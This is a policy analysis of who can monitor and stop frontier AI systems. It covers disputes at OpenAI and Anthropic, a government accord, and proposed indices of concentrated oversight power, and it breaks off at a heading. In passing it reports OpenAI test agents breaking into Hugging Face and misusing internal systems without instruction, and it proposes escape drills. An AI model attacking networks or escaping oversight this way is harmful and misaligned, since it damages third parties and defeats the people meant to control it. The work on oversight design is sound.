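Outside investigators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

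According to Wang, OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a reason that did not concern evaluators. She wrote that she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. But she said the reasons for the three dismissals did not make sense, and she warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a story by the broadcaster NPR, reports the three accounts and OpenAI's denial.

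OpenAI says that the three AI safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which the company shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "significant breach of trust".

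The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers have not seen a written case against them, and OpenAI has not published one. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the matter believed the researchers, but they had no more access to the evidence than anyone else.

The dismissals could weaken monitoring even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Companies need to protect secrets, and an evaluator who received stolen code would be a security risk. But OpenAI itself investigated the alleged breaches, judged them and imposed the penalty, and no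 independent body had to examine the evidence first.

On 8 October, the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect people's ability to monitor what models are doing. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### The June order against Anthropic

The clearest case of a government using its power to stop AI systems came in June, when the Commerce Department issued an order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone until the department relented on 30 June.

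The department judged the danger and issued the order, and Anthropic carried it out. The department did not need to hold a hearing or write a general standard first, so the order came quickly, but nobody outside the department had to test whether the evidence justified the order. A hearing might have shown that Anthropic could not obey without cutting off American customers.

Anthropic had few ways to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the restrictions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The case could easily have outlasted the restrictions.

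The government has a serious security case for acting quickly. In *Locked Down*, Leicht compares frontier AI with tanks, missiles and supercomputers, which states brought under their control because private owners could have used them to challenge the state. He describes Anthropic's leading systems as cyberweapons that could undermine critical infrastructure, and notes that OpenAI's model attacked another company without anyone telling it to. The danger will grow as similar capabilities spread to models that people can run on their own computers. A company has no duty to defend the country from such threats and may not know what foreign intelligence services are planning.

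This reasoning supports a power to restrict dangerous models, but it does not show that one department should be able to use that power without review. Leicht expects states to increase their control over AI and accepts many of their security concerns. But he warns that blind trust in governments could leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He prefers security measures that also distribute some of the power.

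The order may have influenced other companies. OpenAI submitted Astra to the government's voluntary review before releasing it in September, three months after its competitor had withdrawn two models at the government's insistence. A company may wonder what the Commerce Department will do if it refuses such a review. The government can therefore put pressure on a company over a release without issuing an order, which leaves the company no formal decision to appeal.

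### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February, the Defense Department and Anthropic clashed over whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

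Here a company was trying to restrict the state's use of AI. Anthropic's two conditions were a form of intervention, because they would have kept a system from doing things its customer wanted. The Pentagon replied that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Elected officials have a better claim to make that decision than a company's executives. But the department was using its power as a customer to punish a company for keeping a safeguard, and mass surveillance is one of the abuses that most worry people who fear concentrated power.

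Anthropic could appeal in this case. It sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. The courts reached different results, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could dismiss the judges. Both rulings came within weeks, so independent review of a decision about AI doesn't have to take years.

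### "Presidential regulation"

Critics use "presidential regulation" to mean controlling AI through the president's orders, officials' letters and agreements with company leaders instead of laws passed by Congress. They mainly complain that companies and the public cannot predict what it will require. In early June, Trump created a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models and then relented. By the end of September, the president was praising companies for policing themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm analysis, says the White House apparently "went in the other direction" after June.

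Unpredictable rules give officials more power over companies. If a law specifies which models need approval, a company that follows it can release a product without asking for favours. Executives have a reason to stay on good terms with the president if approval depends on his current view, and they may hesitate to criticise his policies or refuse a contract. An official could also treat two equally dangerous models differently because one company was friendlier, and outsiders would struggle to prove it without a published standard.

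The administration can answer that models are improving quickly and Congress has not passed a law, and that the president, unlike the heads of AI companies, was elected. A president can also reverse a bad decision within days, and in June one was reversed within a month. These are good arguments for letting the executive act first in an emergency, but weaker ones for leaving the rules unwritten between emergencies, when Congress has time to write them.

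Leicht describes the government's moves as scrambles rather than plots, and says officials often partly reverse them. He thinks something usually remains after each reversal, so control over information and power gradually becomes more concentrated. The June episode only partly fits this pattern. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions, but it had shown every AI company that it was willing to apply export law to a model.

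### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI.) The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
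2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows that governments might later turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could both pass even if one audit was much harder than the other.

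On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it would put its internal controls in place. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

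The order of these deadlines is odd. The auditors should be in place a month before the companies must settle the minimum standards, so some may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. They could use the time to influence the standards, or they could end up checking whatever the company already does. The companies also committed more firmly to the standards than to the board meeting, which they would only "aim" to hold.

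Even a well-chosen auditor will have limited evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate when they cover several agents working together instead of single models. The Hugging Face break-in involved agents working together, so an auditor who tested them separately might have found nothing unusual.

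The government helped to create the accord but left itself very few decisions under it. Companies observe their own models, judge the results, order any changes and carry them out. Auditors and board committees review this work. If an auditor reports a serious fault and the company disagrees, the accord does not empower the auditor to stop the model or the government to settle the dispute. Because companies hold most of the decision rights, the accord is closer to private control with public sponsorship than to a true hybrid. The president could still put pressure on a company that ignored its promises, but he would be using powers from outside the accord, such as export law or government contracts.

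It is too early to say whether the accord works. The first deadlines came three months after the signing, and hiring an auditor is a much easier test than acting on an auditor's unwelcome finding.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who had the evidence | Who decided | Time taken | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test and Hugging Face | OpenAI's staff; later also Hugging Face and outside researchers | OpenAI | Nearly eight weeks from first sighting to stopping the tests | Nothing before the harm; police, state investigators and METR afterwards |
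| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic, then METR | Anthropic | More than three months from the earliest tests in April to disclosure, at most four | METR, which cannot order changes |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | OpenAI and the three employees | OpenAI | Immediate removal, according to Korbak | A letter to the company's own safety committee |
| June order against Anthropic | Commerce Department and Anthropic | Commerce Department | Order and reversal within a month | The same department, or a difficult court case |
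| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Both sides | Defense Department and the president | First court ruling within weeks of the lawsuit | Federal courts |
| White House accord | Companies and the auditors they hire | Companies | Three to four months from signing to the deadlines | Board committees; no legal route |

These cases can support the view that the controller's identity matters most. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep testing its models, and its staff let the test continue. The Commerce Department could threaten criminal penalties, which no company can do to another. In the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance, and the government did not want a supplier to set that condition.

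The cases fit the concentration view at least as well. OpenAI and the Commerce Department are very different organisations, but each judged its own evidence and decided when to reverse course. Much of the correction came from people who did not depend on the decision-maker. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had recognised it, an independent researcher found the early probing, and a judge blocked the Pentagon's measures. They needed their own evidence and the freedom to act on it, but they did not need better motives than OpenAI's staff or the department's officials.

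The two explanations are hard to separate because the controller's identity and the concentration of its powers changed together. A fair comparison would need at least four kinds of case: a company that held all the powers, a company that shared them, a government that held them all and a government that shared them. In the Hugging Face case, a company held all the powers, and the June order is close to a case of a government holding them all. The Pentagon dispute is the nearest example of a government under an independent check, but it concerned a contract rather than a dangerous test. No company in these cases ran a test that an outside body could have stopped.

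The controllers also faced different problems. OpenAI had to interpret confusing activity inside its own network, while the Commerce Department had to decide who could use two finished products. OpenAI may therefore have been slower because its task was harder. If the department had been monitoring OpenAI's agents, it might also have taken eight weeks or longer.

The choice of cases is also a problem because the public hears about AI oversight mainly when something goes wrong. If a company stops 19 of every 20 dangerous tests without anyone outside learning of it, its public record will include only the one it failed to stop. Government failures may be missing too, because officials can classify them. Comparing known failures could therefore make companies look worse than governments simply because more company failures became public.

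The cases were also not independent of one another. The accord followed a summer of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the same few companies appear in nearly every case. All the public decisions came from one administration, and another president might have used the same powers very differently.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw agents misusing Artifactory and let the test continue. On 19 July, they saw further signs of misuse and stopped it. The company had the same owners and powers on both dates, so neither its ownership nor the concentration of its powers can explain the change. But the responders had new information in July, including an outage and a more obvious attack on OpenAI's own systems. A clear rule about when to stop might have led them to stop the test in June, regardless of who owned the company or how many bodies shared the power to stop its tests.

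## How to measure the concentration of monitoring and intervention

To find out whether concentration matters more than the controller's identity, researchers need a measure that gives a company and a state the same score when they hold the same powers. Economists and voting theorists have suitable indices, designed for markets, shareholdings and parliaments. Nobody has yet shown that any of these indices predicts how well people oversee an AI system. For now, they are most useful for comparing two ways of organising the same decision.

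### The procedure

1. Choose one decision, such as whether to halt a particular test, and set the time within which somebody has to make it.
2. List the actors at each of the five steps of oversight, from observing to reviewing.
3. Estimate each actor's effective share of monitoring and of stop power. Each set of shares must add up to 100 percent.
4. Correct for dependence by moving an actor's share to whoever controls its funding, access, appointments or infrastructure.
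5. Compute how concentrated each function is, how far the two overlap and, if several bodies vote on a stop, how much voting power each has.
6. Test the result against a past incident or a drill, and revise the shares if they gave a false picture.

The procedure starts from a single decision because figures for a whole industry can hide a monopoly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures business ties between AI companies from November 2022 to October 2026. The AI-model part of the network has 1,204 members, and its ties are as dispersed as if about 28 companies shared them equally. Yet only OpenAI could stop the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The choice of index also matters, because the network became more unequal over the period while its effective number of companies rose.

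The shares also depend on the time limit. A regulator that can obtain a developer's logs within a month may have a large share of monitoring for a decision about next year's model, but it has almost none for a decision about an agent that is attacking a network now.

### Estimating effective shares

Statutes and organisation charts show who is supposed to decide, but someone else may decide in practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a score for this gap between official and actual authority inside companies, based partly on comparing decision logs with the official lines of authority. Shariff has not yet tested the score. For an AI developer, a similar comparison would show who cancelled earlier test runs and whether anyone overruled them.

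Where records are poor, experts could divide 100 points among the actors according to how much of the decisive evidence each would supply in time, and then do the same for stop power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Delphi method for a related task. Experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of all the answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity makes a campaigner less likely to defer to an expert from a large AI company. But experts who read the same news reports can agree and still be wrong, so the analyst should publish the range of answers as well as the average.

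A developer may also withhold information that would show how much it controls. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes adapting banking rules to AI, handles missing information about a model by using the most cautious estimate that the evidence allows. The same rule would work here. If an evaluator might hold between 20 and 40 percent of monitoring, and the developer refuses to clarify, the analyst would use 20 percent, so withholding the information would make the developer's score worse.

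Stop power is harder to divide into shares, because the authority to order a stop and the practical ability to carry it out may lie with different actors, as they did in the June order against Anthropic. To estimate the Commerce Department's share, an analyst would ask what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. The threat of criminal penalties made a refusal unlikely, so the department had a substantial share even though it could not operate the controls.

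### Correcting for dependence

The correction for an evaluator's dependence on a developer should be based on the strongest tie between them, not the average of their ties. An evaluator might have its own money but lose all access to a model if it displeased the developer. Averaging its financial and access ties would make it look half independent, although the developer could still silence it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a similar principle at NASA, where the people who check safety-critical software have separate technical staff, managers and budgets. The paper's quickest test of a supervisor's independence is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

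*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews two approaches from research on corporate ownership that can be used to decide how much of a share to move. The "ultimate control" method follows a chain of shareholders upwards until it reaches one that nobody else controls. It treats anyone with more than a fixed percentage of the votes, such as 20 percent, as being in control. Flow-based methods instead pass influence along the chain in proportion to each holding, so influence usually weakens with distance.

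Suppose a developer provides 30 percent of an evaluator's income. The ultimate control method would assign the evaluator's whole share of monitoring to the developer, whereas a proportional method would assign 30 percent of it. The ultimate control method suits cases where an evaluator depends on a developer for access, because the developer can usually withdraw that access completely. The proportional method suits funding from many donors, none of whom could shut down the evaluator on their own.

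These corrections can greatly change the measured concentration. Abeltino and colleagues cite a study of transnational corporations that counted indirect as well as direct holdings. It found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6 percent of the total, controlled nearly 80 percent of the corporations' operating revenue.

Analysts can easily overlook shared infrastructure. Two evaluators with different funders may run the same test suite on the same cloud provider's computers. Neither controls the other, so it would be wrong to move one's share to the other. But if the cloud provider could shut both out, the analyst can move part of each evaluator's share to the provider. A flaw in the test suite would also make both fail together, but the analyst should report that common weakness without moving any share.

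### The Herfindahl index and overlap

Let *m*ᵢ be actor *i*'s share of monitoring after the correction, and *s*ᵢ its share of stop power, both written as fractions. The three basic measures are:

- Concentration of monitoring: the sum of *m*ᵢ² over all actors.
- Concentration of stop power: the sum of *s*ᵢ² over all actors.
- Overlap: the sum of *m*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ over all actors.

The Herfindahl index is the sum of squared shares. Competition authorities use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1 when one actor holds everything and 1/*n* when *n* actors have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so an actor with 80 percent contributes 0.64 and one with 20 percent only 0.04. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in AI supply chains, explains that dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of equal actors.

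US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on a scale that runs to 10,000, which corresponds to 0.18 here. Five independent bodies with equal shares of stop power would score 0.2, although few people would call that power dangerously concentrated. The merger threshold is therefore a poor standard for oversight, and nobody has established a better one.

Overlap shows how far the same actors hold both monitoring and stop power. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unit of monitoring and a randomly chosen unit of stop power belong to the same actor. It is 1 only if one actor has all of both, and 0 if nobody who monitors has any stop power.

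### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company holds 80 percent of the power to monitor its new agent and all of the power to stop it, while an independent evaluator holds the other 20 percent of the monitoring power. The overlap between the two powers is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. If a state agency replaced the company and held the same shares, the overlap would still be 0.8.

Now suppose the company and the evaluator each hold 40 percent of monitoring and the state holds 20 percent, while the company and the state each have half the stop power. The overlap falls to 0.3:

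(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3

The analyst then learns that the company can end the evaluator's access whenever it likes. The evaluator's 40 percent moves to the company, which now has 80 percent of monitoring, and the overlap rises to 0.5:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

| Arrangement | Concentration of monitoring | Concentration of stop power | Overlap |
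|---|---|---|---|
| Company has 80% of monitoring and all the stop power | 0.68 | 1 | 0.8 |
| State has 80% of monitoring and all the stop power | 0.68 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Powers divided, evaluator independent | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Powers divided, evaluator dependent on the company | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One body does all the monitoring, another has all the stop power | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once the evaluator depends on the company, the effective number of monitors falls from 2.8 to 1.5, the same as when the company dominated both monitoring and intervention. The reform still made the stop power less concentrated, because the state kept its half.

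In the last arrangement, overlap is zero, but a different organisation has a monopoly on each function. If the monitor hid a danger, nobody else would have the evidence, and no other organisation could stop the agent if the second one refused to act. A low overlap is therefore reassuring only if the two Herfindahl indices are also low. With no overlap, every warning also has to pass from one organisation to another.

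In the divided arrangement, the two parties other than the evaluator split the stop power equally, so the overlap is half the share of monitoring that the evaluator does not hold independently. If experts put the evaluator's independent share anywhere between 30 and 50 percent, the overlap lies between 0.35 and 0.25, so their disagreement barely matters. Disagreement about whether the company can silence the evaluator matters more, because the overlap rises from 0.3 to 0.5 if it can.

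### Voting on a stop

Saying that a company and a state each have half the power to stop the agent doesn't specify whether either can stop it alone or both must agree.

The Banzhaf index measures how often one body's vote decides the outcome. For each body, the analyst lists every combination of votes the others could cast and counts those in which that body's vote determines whether the system is stopped. The index is this count divided by the total number of combinations, which is 2^(*n* − 1) for *n* bodies.

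A member's share of the votes can differ widely from its share of the power. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) gives the example of a committee whose members have four, two and one votes. If four votes are enough to pass a decision, the largest member has all the power. If a decision needs all seven votes, the three members have equal power. Raising the threshold from five votes to six leaves the smallest member with no power, yet the Herfindahl index of the members' power stays the same.

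The Banzhaf index cannot distinguish between the two readings of "half the stop power each". If either the company or the state can stop the agent alone, the company's vote matters only when the state votes against a stop. If both must agree, it matters only when the state votes in favour. Under both rules, each body's vote is decisive for one of the other's two possible votes, so each scores 0.5.

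Coleman (1971) defined separate indices for the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it, and *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) gives the formulas. Both start from the number of combinations in which a body's vote is decisive. Dividing this by the number of losing combinations gives the power to initiate action, and dividing it by the number of winning combinations gives the power to prevent action. *Voting in the European Union* describes another Coleman index, the share of all combinations that produce a decision, which measures how easily the group as a whole can act.

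| Rule | Banzhaf index | Power to bring about a stop | Power to prevent a stop | Combinations that end in a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the agent | 0.5 each | 1 each | 0.33 each | 75% |
| Both must agree | 0.5 each | 0.33 each | 1 each | 25% |
| State can order a stop, but the company may ignore it | Company 1, state 0 | Company 1, state 0 | Company 1, state 0 | 50% |

The last rule shows why the analyst has to look beyond formal authority. If a state can order a stop but cannot enforce it, the company's choice always decides the outcome, so the state has no voting power.

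The percentages describe what the rules allow and are not forecasts. The indices treat every combination of votes as equally likely, but real bodies see the same evidence and may want the same result. The error rates calculated earlier for five holders of a stop power are a better guide to how often a rule fails.

### Testing the shares

An estimate remains a guess until an incident or a drill tests it. In June 2026, an analyst assessing OpenAI's cybersecurity test would probably have assigned the company all the stop power and nearly all the monitoring, for an overlap close to 1. The Hugging Face break-in supported the estimate of stop power but not the estimate of monitoring, because outsiders found activity that OpenAI had missed. Estimates should therefore assign outsiders a larger share of monitoring whenever agents are likely to leave traces on other people's servers.

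The indices measure who can act, so they cannot predict whether that person will recognise a danger. For example, OpenAI would have scored the same on the day it let the test continue and on the day it stopped the test.

An analyst who knows how an incident ended can adjust the shares to fit the outcome. Drills avoid this problem if the analyst writes down the shares before the drill. Mehta suggests exercises in which an insider tries to steal a model or an attacker compromises its training. Observers would measure how quickly people assessed the report, how long the intruder remained and whether those affected adopted the remedy. To test stop power, organisers could plant harmless signs of an escape in an agent's logs and record who noticed them, who ordered a stop and when the agent actually stopped.

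One successful drill would still not validate the index. Researchers would need to score many arrangements in advance, then check whether the less concentrated ones caught more dangers or caused fewer needless stops. The public record has too few comparable cases to do this now.

### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues take a different approach. They do not calculate how concentrated power is, but ask organisations to say publicly who holds it. Their three questions are addressed to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

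1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. The number might be how many decisions changed after a challenge. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop can meet the last requirement by admitting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer that admission to a description of a process, and they would publicly record any answer missing one of the four elements as a non-answer.

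They also ask each developer for a "governance map" of who holds each power, who can override them and who must be told about an override. An analyst could use the map to list the actors and estimate their shares. Testing whether an actor can stop a system gives better evidence of that power than an expert's opinion does, and answers to the question about outside checks would reveal many forms of dependence.

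The answers would not show whether one arrangement is more concentrated than another. Two developers might both name an executive who can stop a test and an evaluator who can object, even though one evaluator reads every log and the other sees a monthly summary. Detecting that difference would require the kind of estimate that the indices use. But the indices can show a low overlap in an organisation where nobody knows whose job it is to order a stop.

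The paper's most useful addition is its proposal that developers publish two lengths of time for every new generation of model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed beforehand.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a new model ready every 60 days, but one team needs 75 days to review each of them. The first review ends 75 days after its model is ready. The second starts 15 days late and ends 90 days after its model is ready, and the next two end after 105 and 120 days. By then, the developer has trained several newer models without knowing what was wrong with the older ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unresolved findings "review debt".

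The length of a review does not establish its quality, so they do not claim that a model is safe if checking it takes less time than building it. They therefore want each developer to publish in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. They also expect companies to manipulate the clocks, for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly. Developers would have to keep their own clocks until an outside supervisor existed to keep both.

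The paper's example of a delay worth recording is the gap of about two months between the early signs at OpenAI in May and the company's understanding of them in July. It does not derive a general standard from that case. Its other support comes from fifty older practices, such as football referees, aircraft flight recorders and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear weapon, which it describes only as illustrations. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in wider demand for such reviews. The four requirements are easy to check, but nobody has shown that developers who meet them stop dangerous systems sooner.

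### "Macro-Prudential AI Governance"

Mehta's metrics measure the risk of a model and the quality of its testing. Macro-prudential rules in banking protect the financial system as a whole, partly by making riskier banks hold more capital. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards for AI systems that could do more damage or have had less testing. He applies this to systems that developers use internally, and proposes three metrics:

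- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the system's autonomy and one for how many other systems and users it can affect.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to break the system, after multiplying each group's hours by weights for independence and access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the system behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

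His worked example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its factors are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives a risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed too little, Mehta instead uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the risk to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest category.

The testing figures bear more directly on who monitors. Experts have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but only 588 count after weighting.

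| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total is below Mehta's illustrative minimum of 1,000 hours, and the agent's robustness score of 0.62 is below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to production software, freeze its expansion and pay for an independent evaluation.

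These weights serve a different purpose from the dependence correction. Mehta discounts work by dependent testers because it is less reliable, which leaves the developer's team with 61 percent of the weighted hours. To measure who controls the evidence, an analyst should count the dependent part of the contractor's work as the developer's. If the contractor has an independence of 0.7, 30 percent of its work goes to the developer, whose share is then 85 percent with access weighted as before. Because the developer alone can stop the agent, overlap is 0.85. Mehta's weights would give an overlap of 0.61 and make the developer look less dominant.

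Mehta's proposal could also increase concentration elsewhere. Developers would send reports to a government clearinghouse, and he suggests that in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security receive them while CAISI does the technical work. Both belong to the Commerce Department, which also holds the export powers it used against Anthropic. Mehta recognises that a coordinator might spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, and he proposes legal limits on the use of reports and a right to go to court.

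All of Mehta's thresholds are illustrative, and the paper contains no experiments. Mehta himself raises the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking might give false assurance. Banks have audited accounts and market prices that continually reveal their condition, but AI developers have no equivalent. An overlap of 0.3 might also give false assurance if nobody can verify the shares used to calculate it.

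### Other published indices

Kim and colleagues' proposed index is the closest published attempt to measure power over AI, though they have not yet published any scores. It would cover academia, civil society, governments and technology companies, and describe how each affects the others. Each relationship would have several dimensions, including the resources one actor can use, the actions it can influence and what the other would lose by refusing. They warn against reducing these dimensions to a single number, because an actor may have a great deal of money but no legal authority.

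*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, with pilot results for AI providers. The index scores how far the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use, but it does not measure who can order a system to be stopped. Mushkani checked whether different raters agreed and how much the results changed under different assumptions. These checks show whether a score is stable, not whether a provider with a high score is better at stopping dangerous systems.

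None of these indices has been validated as a measure of the power to monitor and stop AI. Supply chain studies apply the Herfindahl index to real data, but they measure trade and business ties.

### What the scores miss

A state can command companies and evaluators even when it holds a small share of both monitoring and intervention. In the invented example with an independent evaluator, overlap is 0.3 under normal conditions. If nobody could restrain the state and it could force everyone to obey, all the shares would move to it and overlap would rise to 1. An analyst should report both figures and say what would have to fail before the higher one applied, such as a court's power to block an order.

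The costs that Kim and colleagues include in their index would help here, because the difference between the two sides' costs is a better indicator of coercion than either side's share. The Commerce Department had little to lose by sending the June letter, while Anthropic could have lost a great deal by refusing it.

Shares also don't show when the actors can stop little or none of a system. Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, and the company and the state can together shut down only 10 percent of the running copies. If each can shut down half of those, the Herfindahl index of stop power is 0.5, the same as if each could shut down half of all the copies. The analyst therefore also needs to report how much of the system the actors could stop together. If they could stop none of it, the shares are undefined.

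Voting rules can produce a similar paralysis. If five bodies must all agree to a stop, each has a fifth of the voting power, which looks well dispersed. But only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes leads to a stop, so Coleman's index of the group's ability to act is about 3 percent.

The indices also do not distinguish duplicated work from divided work. Two auditors each count as having half of the monitoring whether both read all of a developer's logs or each reads a different half. One auditor can catch what the other missed only if both read the same logs, but dividing the logs may make the auditors harder to bribe, as in Laffont and Martimort's model.

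Companies would also have a reason to manipulate a score that carried legal consequences. If a law set a maximum overlap, a company could meet it on paper by moving its monitoring to a new charity that it funded. Mehta expects developers to manipulate his metrics in similar ways, and proposes standard scoring rules, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reporting. For overlap, the auditors would have to concentrate on the dependence correction, because that step would reveal the charity's dependence on the company and relies most on judgement.

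## What other fields show about separating monitors from enforcers

AI oversight is too new to show whether separating monitors from enforcers prevents harm, but other industries have tried it for decades. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial at polluting factories in India. Economists have also compared bank supervisors across countries, but these comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The histories of nuclear power, offshore drilling, aviation and British banking show in more detail how divided oversight works or fails.

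### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Monitoring is formally separate from enforcement, since private auditors measure the pollution and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board can fine a factory, close it or have its water and electricity cut off. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that some auditors reported measurements they had never taken.

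In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board tested a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
2. Payment from a central pool: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported.
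3. Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

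The researchers also sent back-checkers to some factories under the old system without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checkers found that 59 percent did. Auditors tended to report readings slightly under the limit, which made a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

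| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them. This is good evidence that finding trustworthy monitors is not enough, although the trial did not compare public with private controllers.

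### What happened to the pollution

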